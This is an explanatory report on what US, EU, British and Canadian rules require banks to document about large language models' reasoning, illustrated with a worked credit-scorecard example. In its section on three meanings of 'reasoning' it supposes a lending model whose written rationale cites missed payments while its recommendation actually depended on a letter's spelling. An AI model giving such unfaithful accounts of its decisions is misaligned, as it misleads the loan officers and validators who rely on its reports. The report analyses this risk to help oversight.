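# Documenting the reasoning of large language models: what the rules ask for and what evidence would satisfy them

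## What it meant to document a statistical model, and what a language model changes

Model documentation is the written account of a model's purpose, design, data, assumptions, tests and limits, which a firm keeps for reviewers who did not build the model. Banks produce a lot of it because they rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value their holdings and calculate how much capital they need, and their supervisors expect them to document those models thoroughly.

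Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to take over some of the work in the same institutions. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the US bank Wells Fargo but not on the bank's behalf, describes tools that summarise customers' phone calls and chatbots that gather outside research for credit memos, the papers in which a bank sets out the case for a loan. As with earlier models, a reviewer of such a tool needs to know how it turns its input into its output. For a language model, nobody ever wrote those steps down, because they were produced by training and not designed by anyone.

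### The standard of 2011

Two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set the documentation standard in April 2011 with their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies asked for enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model" can understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. In April 2026, supervisors replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative AI, but the 2011 text still explains more fully what a reader should be able to learn from the documentation.

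The agencies define model risk as the chance of bad consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Model risk management is the set of practices a firm uses to control that risk. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds misunderstanding of a model's limits and assumptions as another cause of bad consequences, and documentation is the obvious remedy for that. The agencies observed that developers who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it, and told banks to provide incentives to do so.

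In validation, people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result examine whether it performs as intended and where it does not. Developers may do part of the testing themselves if an independent party then reviews that work critically. The agencies named conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as the core of validation.

To judge conceptual soundness, a validator checks whether the developers can justify the model's design, assumptions and data. The validator reads their evidence for each choice, compares the design with alternatives, and changes the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes by about as much as it should. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model, so the validator of a model that forecasts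 default within a year must wait a year for the evidence. The agencies did not accept good results on data held back during development as a substitute. Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks while the model is in use, because customers and markets change.

All of this relies on what the agencies called effective challenge, which means critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks the incentive to challenge it, and even a brilliant validator lacks influence if nobody has to listen to them.

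### A scorecard that meets the standard

Credit scoring puts a number on the risk that a borrower poses, and lenders use it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), to evaluate applications, find prospective borrowers and manage existing accounts. The traditional instrument is the scorecard, a formula that adds up points for a handful of facts about the applicant. Here is a small invented one:

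log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.03 × credit utilisation (%) + 0.5 × missed payments − 0.1 × years at address

Credit utilisation is the share of available credit the applicant already uses. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. A score *s* corresponds to a default probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of zero means 50%. Suppose the lender declines every applicant who scores above zero, a lenient cut-off that keeps the numbers simple.

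An applicant with 80% utilisation, two missed payments and one year at her address scores 1.3, which corresponds to a 79% probability of default, and the lender declines her. To explain the decision, the lender compares her with a reference applicant it would accept, who has 30% utilisation, no missed payments and five years at his address. He scores −1.6, which corresponds to a 17% probability of default.

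| Characteristic | Declined applicant | Reference applicant | Coefficient × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (%) | 80 | 30 | 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −0.1 × (−4) = 0.4 |
| Total gap in score | 1.3 | −1.6 | 2.9 |

The gap of 2.9 splits exactly into a share for each characteristic. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, give the rule for any linear model, which is to multiply the characteristic's coefficient by the difference between the two applicants' values. Utilisation has the largest share, followed by missed payments and then the short time at the address. This ranking is useful because a US lender must give declined applicants specific reasons, and the rules of the CFPB, the consumer-finance regulator, require those reasons to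 accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

The file on this scorecard could be short and still meet the 2011 standard. It would state the model's purpose, explain why the developers chose these three variables, describe the loans they used to estimate the coefficients, and give the formula. The formula shows the key assumptions that a second missed payment adds as much to the score as the first, and that it adds the same amount whether the applicant uses 10% or 90% of her credit. Someone unfamiliar with the model can recompute any decision with a pocket calculator. Before running the model, the validator knows that ten more points of utilisation will add 0.3 to any applicant's score. After a year, the validator can compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones.

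Even here, the explanation involves choices that the file has to record. A different reference applicant, with 60% utilisation, no missed payments and five years at the address, scores −0.7 and also passes, but the gap of 2.0 now splits into 0.6 for utilisation, 1.0 for missed payments and 0.4 for time at the address, so missed payments become the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a simulation with a more flexible model, which adds up many small decision trees. For one applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation, delinquency contributed most to the gap when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. With the same record and model, revolving credit contributed most when she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories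 were closer to hers and whose utilisation averaged 27%. Nair and colleagues list several defensible references, including the median of each characteristic and the accepted point nearest to the applicant, and leave the choice to the lender.

The exact split also depends on the formula being a plain sum. If the formula gains a term of 0.005 × utilisation × missed payments, missed payments weigh more on applicants who are already close to their credit limits. The gap against the original reference applicant grows by 0.8, which belongs to both characteristics jointly. Nair and colleagues divide it by replacing the applicant's values with the reference values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect. Lowering utilisation from 80 to 30 removes 0.5 from the new term if the two missed payments are still counted, and nothing if they have already been set to zero, so utilisation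 gets 0.25. The same method gives missed payments 0.55. This is an application of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. It works for any function of named inputs, though the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each added input, from four for two inputs to eight for three.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model consists mostly of weights, usually billions of numbers, which don't change while it is in use. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure to adjust them, rather than setting them by hand. The procedure first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and later so that it produces answers that people or automatic graders rate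 highly.

When a loan officer submits a prompt, the computer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which multiply them by weights and mix information from different parts of the text. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations depend on the prompt.

The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's probability, the computer raises e to the power of that token's score and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. With only two candidates, this is the same conversion the scorecard uses, applied to the difference between their scores. If "decline" scores 1.3 higher than "approve", its probability is 79%. This is the probability that the next word will be "decline", and it does not directly measure the chance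 that the applicant will default.

The computer then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. In this example, it would print "approve" in about one run in five. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds. The computer divides every score by the temperature before calculating the probabilities, so at a temperature of 0.5 the 79% becomes 93%. It adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

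Many current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. The same weights produce its tokens in the same way as any others. Each token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so this text can influence the answer.

### What no longer fits

The scorecard's developers chose its three variables, but nobody chooses the variables of a language model, which takes whatever text it is given as input. The spelling in a covering letter or the order of the documents enters the computation along with the payment record. A validator also has no stated theory to examine. Developers can describe the architecture and the training method, which explains how the weights were produced but not why one applicant's file leads to "decline". A reader could understand the scorecard from its four coefficients, but a reader given every weight of a language model would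 have a complete mathematical specification and understand almost nothing.

Shapley-type methods are hard to apply to language models. They need a reference to compare an input against, and it is hard to say what an acceptable counterpart to a letter would be. They also need separate inputs to swap, and a prompt can contain thousands of tokens. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the methods are still usable but require a lot of computation, and note that they tie the explanation to single tokens or words. They distinguish explaining one output, for example by tracing each fact in a summary to its source, from explaining the model in general, which is what the 2011 standard asks for. They consider the general explanation significantly harder and think it may require a new idea of what an explanation is.

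A language model's output is also a problem, because the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be expert opinion or other qualitative material, as long as the output was a number. A summary of a phone call is not a quantitative estimate, and the agencies put more qualitative approaches outside the guidance, though they still expected rigorous controls over them. A lender could instruct a language model to write "default probability: 20%", but the digits would be sampled tokens like the rest of the text, and only outcomes analysis could show whether they should count as an estimate.

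For much of this work, such as writing summaries, no later event shows whether the output was right, so outcomes analysis has nothing to compare it with. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose rating summaries for completeness, misrepresented facts and fluency. They expect banks to use automatic scores, checked against human judgement on a sample, because human raters are expensive. Where the model recommends loan decisions, the lender does eventually learn about defaults, but mostly for the loans it granted. Credit scoring has long had this same gap.

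Repeating a decision is easy with a scorecard but takes preparation with a language model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend that developers document all the sampling settings, including those of the random-number generator. Where exact repetition fails, developers should measure how much the meaning of the answer varies from run to run. They warn that the same prompt with the same settings may give different results in the development and production environments. Different employees will also word the same request differently, which may affect the quality of the answers.

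A scorecard does one job, but the same language model can do that job, draft marketing letters and perform many other tasks. The model's file should begin with a clear statement of purpose, and a language model has no single purpose to state. A lender can instead describe and test its own application, which is a particular version of the model used with particular instructions and settings for a particular task. Because the model can do other tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend restricting the tool to the approved one.

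The model also usually comes from an outside supplier. In 2011 the agencies expected vendors to provide developmental evidence, test results and a statement of limitations. Where a bank could not see the code, they told it to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking, the comparison with other models or data. They also wanted a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the product. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that suppliers of language models share limited detail about development, and that the training data are so vast that nobody can realistically test their integrity. The 2011 guidance allows for such gaps. If a bank cannot carry out a necessary validation step before it uses a model, it should document that fact, tell users and senior management, and add other controls to compensate.

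### Three meanings of "reasoning"

When people ask a lender to document a language model's reasoning, they may mean any of three things. The first is the computation that turns tokens into activations and then into scores for the next token, which happens whether or not the model writes an explanation. The second is the written reasoning, which is the text the model produces about its answer, either beforehand as a chain of thought or afterwards on request. The third is the justification, which consists of the facts and rules that would make the decision right, such as the lender's policy, the applicant's true record, and the evidence that missed payments predict default. A credit officer could assemble the justification without a language model.

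In the scorecard, the computation, its documentation and its justification are closely linked. The formula is the computation, the file prints the formula, and the loan data justify the coefficients. Even so, Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish what a characteristic adds to an applicant's score from what it adds to the evidence about default once the rest of the record is known. In their illustration, applicants with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and learning about an applicant's revolving credit raises the figure to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, so the characteristic is informative. But if two fields record the same delinquency, each adds nothing once the other is known. A fitted model may still give points for both, so a correct account of the score would be a poor guide to the evidence.

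With a language model, the justification for a decision can be completely separate from the computation that produced it. Suppose a lender gives a model the file of the applicant from the table, and the model writes that she uses too much of her credit and has missed two payments, and recommends declining her. But the recommendation actually depended on the clumsy English in her covering letter, and it changes to "approve" when someone corrects the letter. The written reasoning is then false as a report of the computation, though the decision may still be justified, because the scorecard would have declined her too. If the model instead writes that it recommends declining her because the letter is badly written, and the computation did depend on the letter, the written reasoning is accurate but the decision has no justification.

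Filing the text therefore does not document the computation. The training data includes explanations of credit decisions that mention utilisation and missed payments, so a model can produce such an explanation whatever drove its recommendation. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reports what produced the output. Later training on human ratings directly rewards plausibility. A chain of thought has a better claim to being faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer comes after it and can depend on it. Experiments are needed to determine how much the answer does depend on it.

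Even if an engineer stored every activation behind the recommendation, the lender would still have to justify the recommendation by showing that the factors the model used predict default and that using them is lawful. A sound credit policy establishes that declining this applicant was reasonable, but not that the model applied the policy.

The 2011 standard covers two of the three. "How the model operates" refers to the computation, and conceptual soundness is largely a matter of justification. The agencies left out written reasoning because scorecards produce none. But written reasoning is by far the easiest of the three to collect, so a lender in a hurry will be tempted to use it in place of the other two.

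## Rules on documenting the model as a whole

Which documentation rules apply to a language model depends on who supervises the firm using it, where the firm's customers live and what the firm uses the model for. For example, a bank may want a lending assistant that uses a language model to read an application file and draft a recommendation for a loan officer. In the United States, the federal guidance on model risk excludes such a tool, and the newest federal document on the subject creates no duties. In the European Union, a binding law will require a detailed technical file, but for consumer credit only from December 2027. The British and Canadian supervisors define a model broadly enough to include the assistant. All of these rules concern the system as a whole, while other laws require lenders to give reasons to individual applicants they decline.

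### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 standard with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, so bank policies that still cite either one are out of date. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they use unusually many models or unusually complex ones.

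They also state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. In a footnote they keep the option of acting against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank therefore faces no criticism just for having too little documentation of a model, but it may face action over losses or legal breaches that result from nobody at the bank understanding the model.

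The passage on documentation has shrunk to two sentences. The agencies now write that "adequate documentation" helps support model risk management, and their examples are mostly administrative: keeping operations going, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and managing repairs to a model. They no longer mention a reader unfamiliar with the model, as the 2011 standard did. This is a loss, because a bank could check whether it met that standard by giving the documentation to a colleague from another department and asking her to explain the model.

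Much of the old content survives in the passage on validation. To validate conceptual soundness, a bank still assesses and documents the model's design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and data selection. It also documents how the developers built and tested the model. If the model comes from a supplier, the bank should understand its design, development data and performance, even if the supplier doesn't share the code, and should document and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business. A validator who follows the new text would ask for much the same documents as before, but the agencies no longer specify how well an outsider should be able to understand them.

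The agencies also allow for models that have no theory to examine. They write that evaluating a model's "theoretical construction" may be important in some cases, but that for other models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or benchmark the model against others. An interpretability measure estimates what an output depended on. Shapley shares, for example, split a credit score among the applicant's characteristics. The agencies don't name a particular measure or say how accurate one must be.

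Benchmarking reveals less about reasoning than the other substitute does. Suppose a bank runs its old scorecard and a new, opaque model on 1,000 past applications, and the two agree on 940. If applicants with missed payments also tend to write clumsy covering letters, a model that reacts to the letters will agree with the scorecard most of the time for the wrong reason. A validator who files only the agreement rate therefore has reassuring evidence about the model's decisions but learns very little about how it works. The 60 disagreements are more informative, since some of them will involve careful payers who write badly.

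None of this applies to the lending assistant, because the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence). They do this in a footnote, explaining that both are novel and changing fast. They expect a bank's own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. Non-generative AI is still covered, but the agencies don't define these terms in the guidance, and the boundary will sometimes be hard to place. For example, a bank could train a language model to read application letters and return only a default probability. The bank would have good grounds to treat that tool as covered, because it produces a quantitative estimate and generates no text, while a chatbot built on the same network would fall outside.

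In April, the agencies promised a joint request for information (an invitation to comment) on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request, published by the FDIC, that mentions agentic AI but concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

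### What OCC examiners look at

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, published as *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). It introduces a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks, to use when they evaluate a bank's AI. Following an executive order, the US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) defines the term as those technologies together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it covers even ordinary chatbots. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of such a system and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

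The framework creates no new requirement. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework's wording is also permissive, with "may" used for what a bank documents and "could" for when controls increase. It is still the best available guide to what an OCC examiner will ask about a language model. The agency describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest.

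The OCC arranges sixteen components, each an area of control such as privacy or cybersecurity, under six pillars:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits the system to take |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is not fit for purpose |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it |
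| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair a failure |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls keep working |

Documentation has its own component under assurance, next to testing, suppliers and internal audit, but several other components also affect what goes into the file. Under purpose, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it may reach, and when a person has to step in. These items suit a language model well because the bank can decide all of them without knowing anything about the model's weights. An examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

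The OCC accepts that validating a model once before launch may not be enough. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a supplier can change the model between them. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to how fast the system changes and how much it relies on third parties. The agency also encourages tests for cases in which a system reacts differently to similar prompts, according to the National Law Review commentary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Every test result in the lending assistant's file therefore needs a date and a model version. If the supplier updates the model in September, the findings of a June validation report may no longer hold.

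This makes suppliers a documentation problem too. Many vendors build their products on another company's language model, and the bank has no contract with that company. The OCC still holds the bank accountable for the risks of using the product. A second commentary in the National Law Review suggests contract terms that would require the vendor to report material changes and give the bank audit rights. Without such terms, the bank may not know that its documentation is out of date.

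### The four tiers, and explainability as a factor

The OCC wants controls to be stricter where a failure would have worse consequences, and considers the sophistication of the technology much less important. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners can consider when sorting uses by risk: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Provenance means where the system comes from, for instance whether the bank built or bought it.

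The result is one of four illustrative tiers. Crowell & Moring reproduce the OCC's profiles and examples, from which the following are the ones closest to lending:

| Tier | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little or no chance of reversal, high impact and at least partial autonomy | Real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it and can intervene | AI-assisted underwriting |
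| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve first; reversible, with limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data, and people fully control it | General questions from employees |

The same language model can appear in all four tiers. If it summarises documents for a credit memo, it belongs in the third tier. If it recommends whether to grant the loan, it is probably in the second, and if the recommendation takes effect immediately without a loan officer, it moves to the first. A bank therefore has to document what people do with the output and show that the human review is real. The OCC warns against reducing the reviewer's role to "a nominal click", and a reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without time to read the files would be hard to defend as a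 safeguard.

Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the OCC's explainability factor as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as adverse action notices, the statements of reasons that US lenders must send to people they turn down. So the OCC ties explainability to a purpose rather than to a general understanding of the model. A recommendation to decline an applicant needs much more explanation than a document summary, which may need little beyond a link to the source of each fact.

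A bank cannot meet that test just by filing the model's written rationale, because a notice has to give the factors the lender actually considered. The bank also needs evidence connecting the rationale to the output.

A bank also cannot calculate how much poor explainability should count, because the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to each tier, as another commentary in the National Law Review notes. One examiner might reasonably place an opaque underwriting tool in a higher tier than a transparent one, while another might just as reasonably leave both in the second tier and ask for more testing of the opaque one.

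A bank with inadequate documentation also faces limited consequences. The usual formal step is a matter requiring attention, a finding that the bank has to correct. According to Crowell & Moring, rules that the OCC and FDIC put into effect on 2 November 2026 allow such a finding only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets the rules' test of material financial risk, so departing from the framework is not enough. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports an objection from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons. The objection has some force because nobody can enforce the framework, but the OCC does include explanation for declined applicants among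 its factors, and the fair-lending statutes bind the bank regardless of what examiners write.

The framework covers only institutions that the OCC supervises, which Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists as national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. For a state-chartered bank, the first place to look is the separate framework that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group of the state agencies, published in September 2026. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that these agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their framework sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The three federal agencies have been asking banks directly, including whether they can clearly track and audit the decisions of their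 AI agents, according to a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could reasonably expect such questions well before any of them becomes a rule.

### The European technical file

Under the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a company that breaches its duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. High-risk systems include those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, and those that evaluate the creditworthiness of individual people, except for fraud detection. A tool that assesses only companies falls outside the credit category, so a bank may have these duties for its consumer loans but not for its corporate ones.

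The legislators made an exception for tools that only prepare a decision or perform a narrow procedural task, unless those tools profile people, that is, evaluate them automatically from their personal data. The lending assistant evaluates an applicant's finances, so its bank should not count on the exception even if an officer makes the final decision.

Most of the documentation duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys a finished scoring tool is normally a deployer, but if it builds its own assistant on a supplier's language model, it is the provider of the high-risk system, even though it did not train the model.

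Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum content. The main items on reasoning are the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also describe the data, explain how it used any pre-trained components from third parties, and include dated and signed test reports. A bank can keep this documentation with the records it already holds under financial services law.

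It is unclear how these phrases apply to a language model. A bank could state the relevance of a scorecard's few coefficients, but not of a language model's billions of weights. "General logic" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the steps of the program that uses the model or the way the model itself reaches an answer. The bank could write that its program builds a prompt from the applicant's payment history and the credit policy, sends it to a named version of a model to get a recommendation, and forwards the answer to an officer. That description would be accurate, and an authority might well accept it as the logic of the system, but it would not explain why the recommendation changes when someone corrects the spelling in the covering letter.

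Other parts of Annex IV help with that by requiring the provider to describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider must also report its measurements of accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. A test showing that the recommendation changes with the spelling belongs with these measurements. On a strict reading, the provider has to document the system's tested behaviour and the reasons for its design, but nothing in the annex clearly requires it to explain the computation behind a given answer.

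Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks, the measures for human oversight and, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system cannot produce reliable explanations could argue that this last item does not apply, but it would still have to show that loan officers can interpret the output in some other way. Useful instructions for the assistant would warn officers that the written rationale may not describe what drove the recommendation, if tests support that warning.

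### What the model's supplier has to disclose

Companies that train language models have their own duties under Article 53, which covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give a shorter set of information to firms that build systems on the model. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

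Annex XI sets out the documentation that the authorities can request, including the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the model is designed to optimise for. Annex XII sets out the documentation for downstream firms, including the architecture, the formats and maximum length of the input, the acceptable uses, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not include the rationale for the design choices.

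So the bank has to explain its own design in the technical file, but Annex XII does not explicitly require the supplier to tell the bank why it trained the model as it did. Two other provisions help the bank get more information. The supplier's information must give the bank a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and Article 25 requires a provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. How much a bank gets will depend on its bargaining position, and a small lender is unlikely to get much more than the standard package.

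The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which suppliers can sign voluntarily to help show compliance, turns the two annexes into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each entry for the EU's AI Office, the national authorities or downstream firms. It has entries for the model's design and for how and why the supplier made its main training decisions, with suggested answers of a few hundred words at most. Such a summary can record that the supplier trained the model on human ratings, and perhaps why, but nobody could use it to work out how the model handles a loan application.

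Suppliers of general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market by then, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Uses such as credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law has until 2 August 2028. A bank that starts on its file now has about a year, and negotiating with a supplier could take up part of that time.

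### Britain and Canada

The British standard remains close to the American one of 2011 and is more demanding in places. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, was published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. It took effect in May 2024 and sets out the PRA's expectations for banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. The PRA expects documentation detailed enough for an independent expert to understand how the model operates, identify its key assumptions and limitations, and replicate the parameter estimates and results.

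The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, whereas the US agencies limit theirs to quantitative estimates. SS1/23 does not name language models, but a tool that turns an application file into a written recommendation clearly fits the PRA's definition. When a bank rates a model's complexity, it may also consider how interpretable and explainable the model is. Replication is the hardest of these expectations to meet with a supplier's language model. The bank can store its prompts and settings and try to reproduce an answer, but it has neither the data nor the computing power to re-estimate the weights. It will have to state this limitation in its documentation and rely on other controls.

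Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued the final text of its *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated institutions, including insurers. OSFI's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods and requires only that the method process input data to generate results, so a bank would struggle to argue that a language model falls outside it. Institutions are to document and review a model throughout its life, from the reason for building it to its retirement, in more depth for riskier models.

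### Rules written for simpler models

Few of these texts explicitly require an explanation of how a model reaches its results. The Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors, found the same pattern more widely. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, September 2025) reports that only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance on model risk. This guidance tends to concentrate on models used for regulatory purposes, such as calculating capital, and much of it does not mention explainability. Explainability is implicit in the provisions on governance, development, documentation, validation and monitoring, because validating a design or documenting its assumptions requires some account of how the model works.

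They conclude that complex AI models would have difficulty meeting these provisions, especially if the models come from a third party. A supervisor who applied the implicit requirement strictly would rule out many such models, but ignoring it would leave validators with no standard for the answers they document.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank could use a model with limited explainability if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank assesses the risks and manages them with adequate safeguards. For calculating capital, where an error can make the bank look safer than it is, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of risk and exposure, or apply an output floor, which is a minimum requirement that holds even if the bank's model gives a lower figure. If a standard formula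 gives a requirement of 100 and the floor is 72.5%, the bank must hold at least 72.5 even if its own model gives 60. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want supervisors to train their staff to evaluate AI models.

The proposal makes sense where a bank can measure performance, as with a model that predicts defaults. It is harder to apply to a tool that writes summaries, because the claim of superior performance would rest on human ratings. The trade-off also concerns safety and soundness, so a bank must still give a declined applicant the reasons the law entitles her to, even if its model predicts better.

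In April 2026, the US agencies moved some way in this direction by accepting interpretability measures and benchmarking as practical alternatives to examining a theory. But their text excludes language models, so a firm has to decide for itself what would be a sufficient account of a language model's reasoning.

| Rule | Status | What the firm documents about reasoning | Language models covered? |
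|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance since April 2026; not enforceable | Design choices, assumptions and data; interpretability measures or benchmarking where more practical | Not if generative or agentic |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Resource for examiners since November 2026; no new requirement | Purpose and limits of use; examiners may consider whether an output traces to a legally sufficient rationale | Yes |
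| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Binding; from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | General logic, design choices with their rationale, relevance of parameters, test results | Yes, in a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding; same date | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output | Yes, in a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 53 with Annexes XI and XII | Binding since August 2025; older models by August 2027 | Design rationale for the authorities; capabilities and limitations for firms downstream | Yes, if general-purpose; partial exemption for open-source models |
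| PRA SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation since May 2024 | Enough for an independent expert to understand the model and replicate its results | Yes, under the broad definition, though not by name |
| OSFI E-23 | Supervisory guideline; from 1 May 2027 | Documentation throughout the model's life, in proportion to its risk | Yes, as an AI method |

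## Rules on explaining a single decision

A validator wants to know how a model behaves across all applications, but an applicant wants to know why the bank declined hers. Suppose the file on the lending assistant reports that correcting the English in covering letters changed the recommendation in 40 of 1,000 test cases. That figure is very useful to a reviewer, but the applicant learns from it only that she may be one of the 40. The bank still owes her an explanation of her own case, however good its file on the model is. US credit law, EU data protection law and the EU's AI Act each impose a duty of this kind, and an explanation that satisfies one may fall short under another.

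### Specific reasons under US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or national origin. It also entitles applicants to a statement of reasons when a lender refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. The OCC's examiners may ask whether an AI tool can support such a statement, but the duty applies to all lenders, including those the OCC doesn't supervise.

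According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The commentary doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". But the lender may not omit a principal reason, such as the age of her car, just because she would find it odd.

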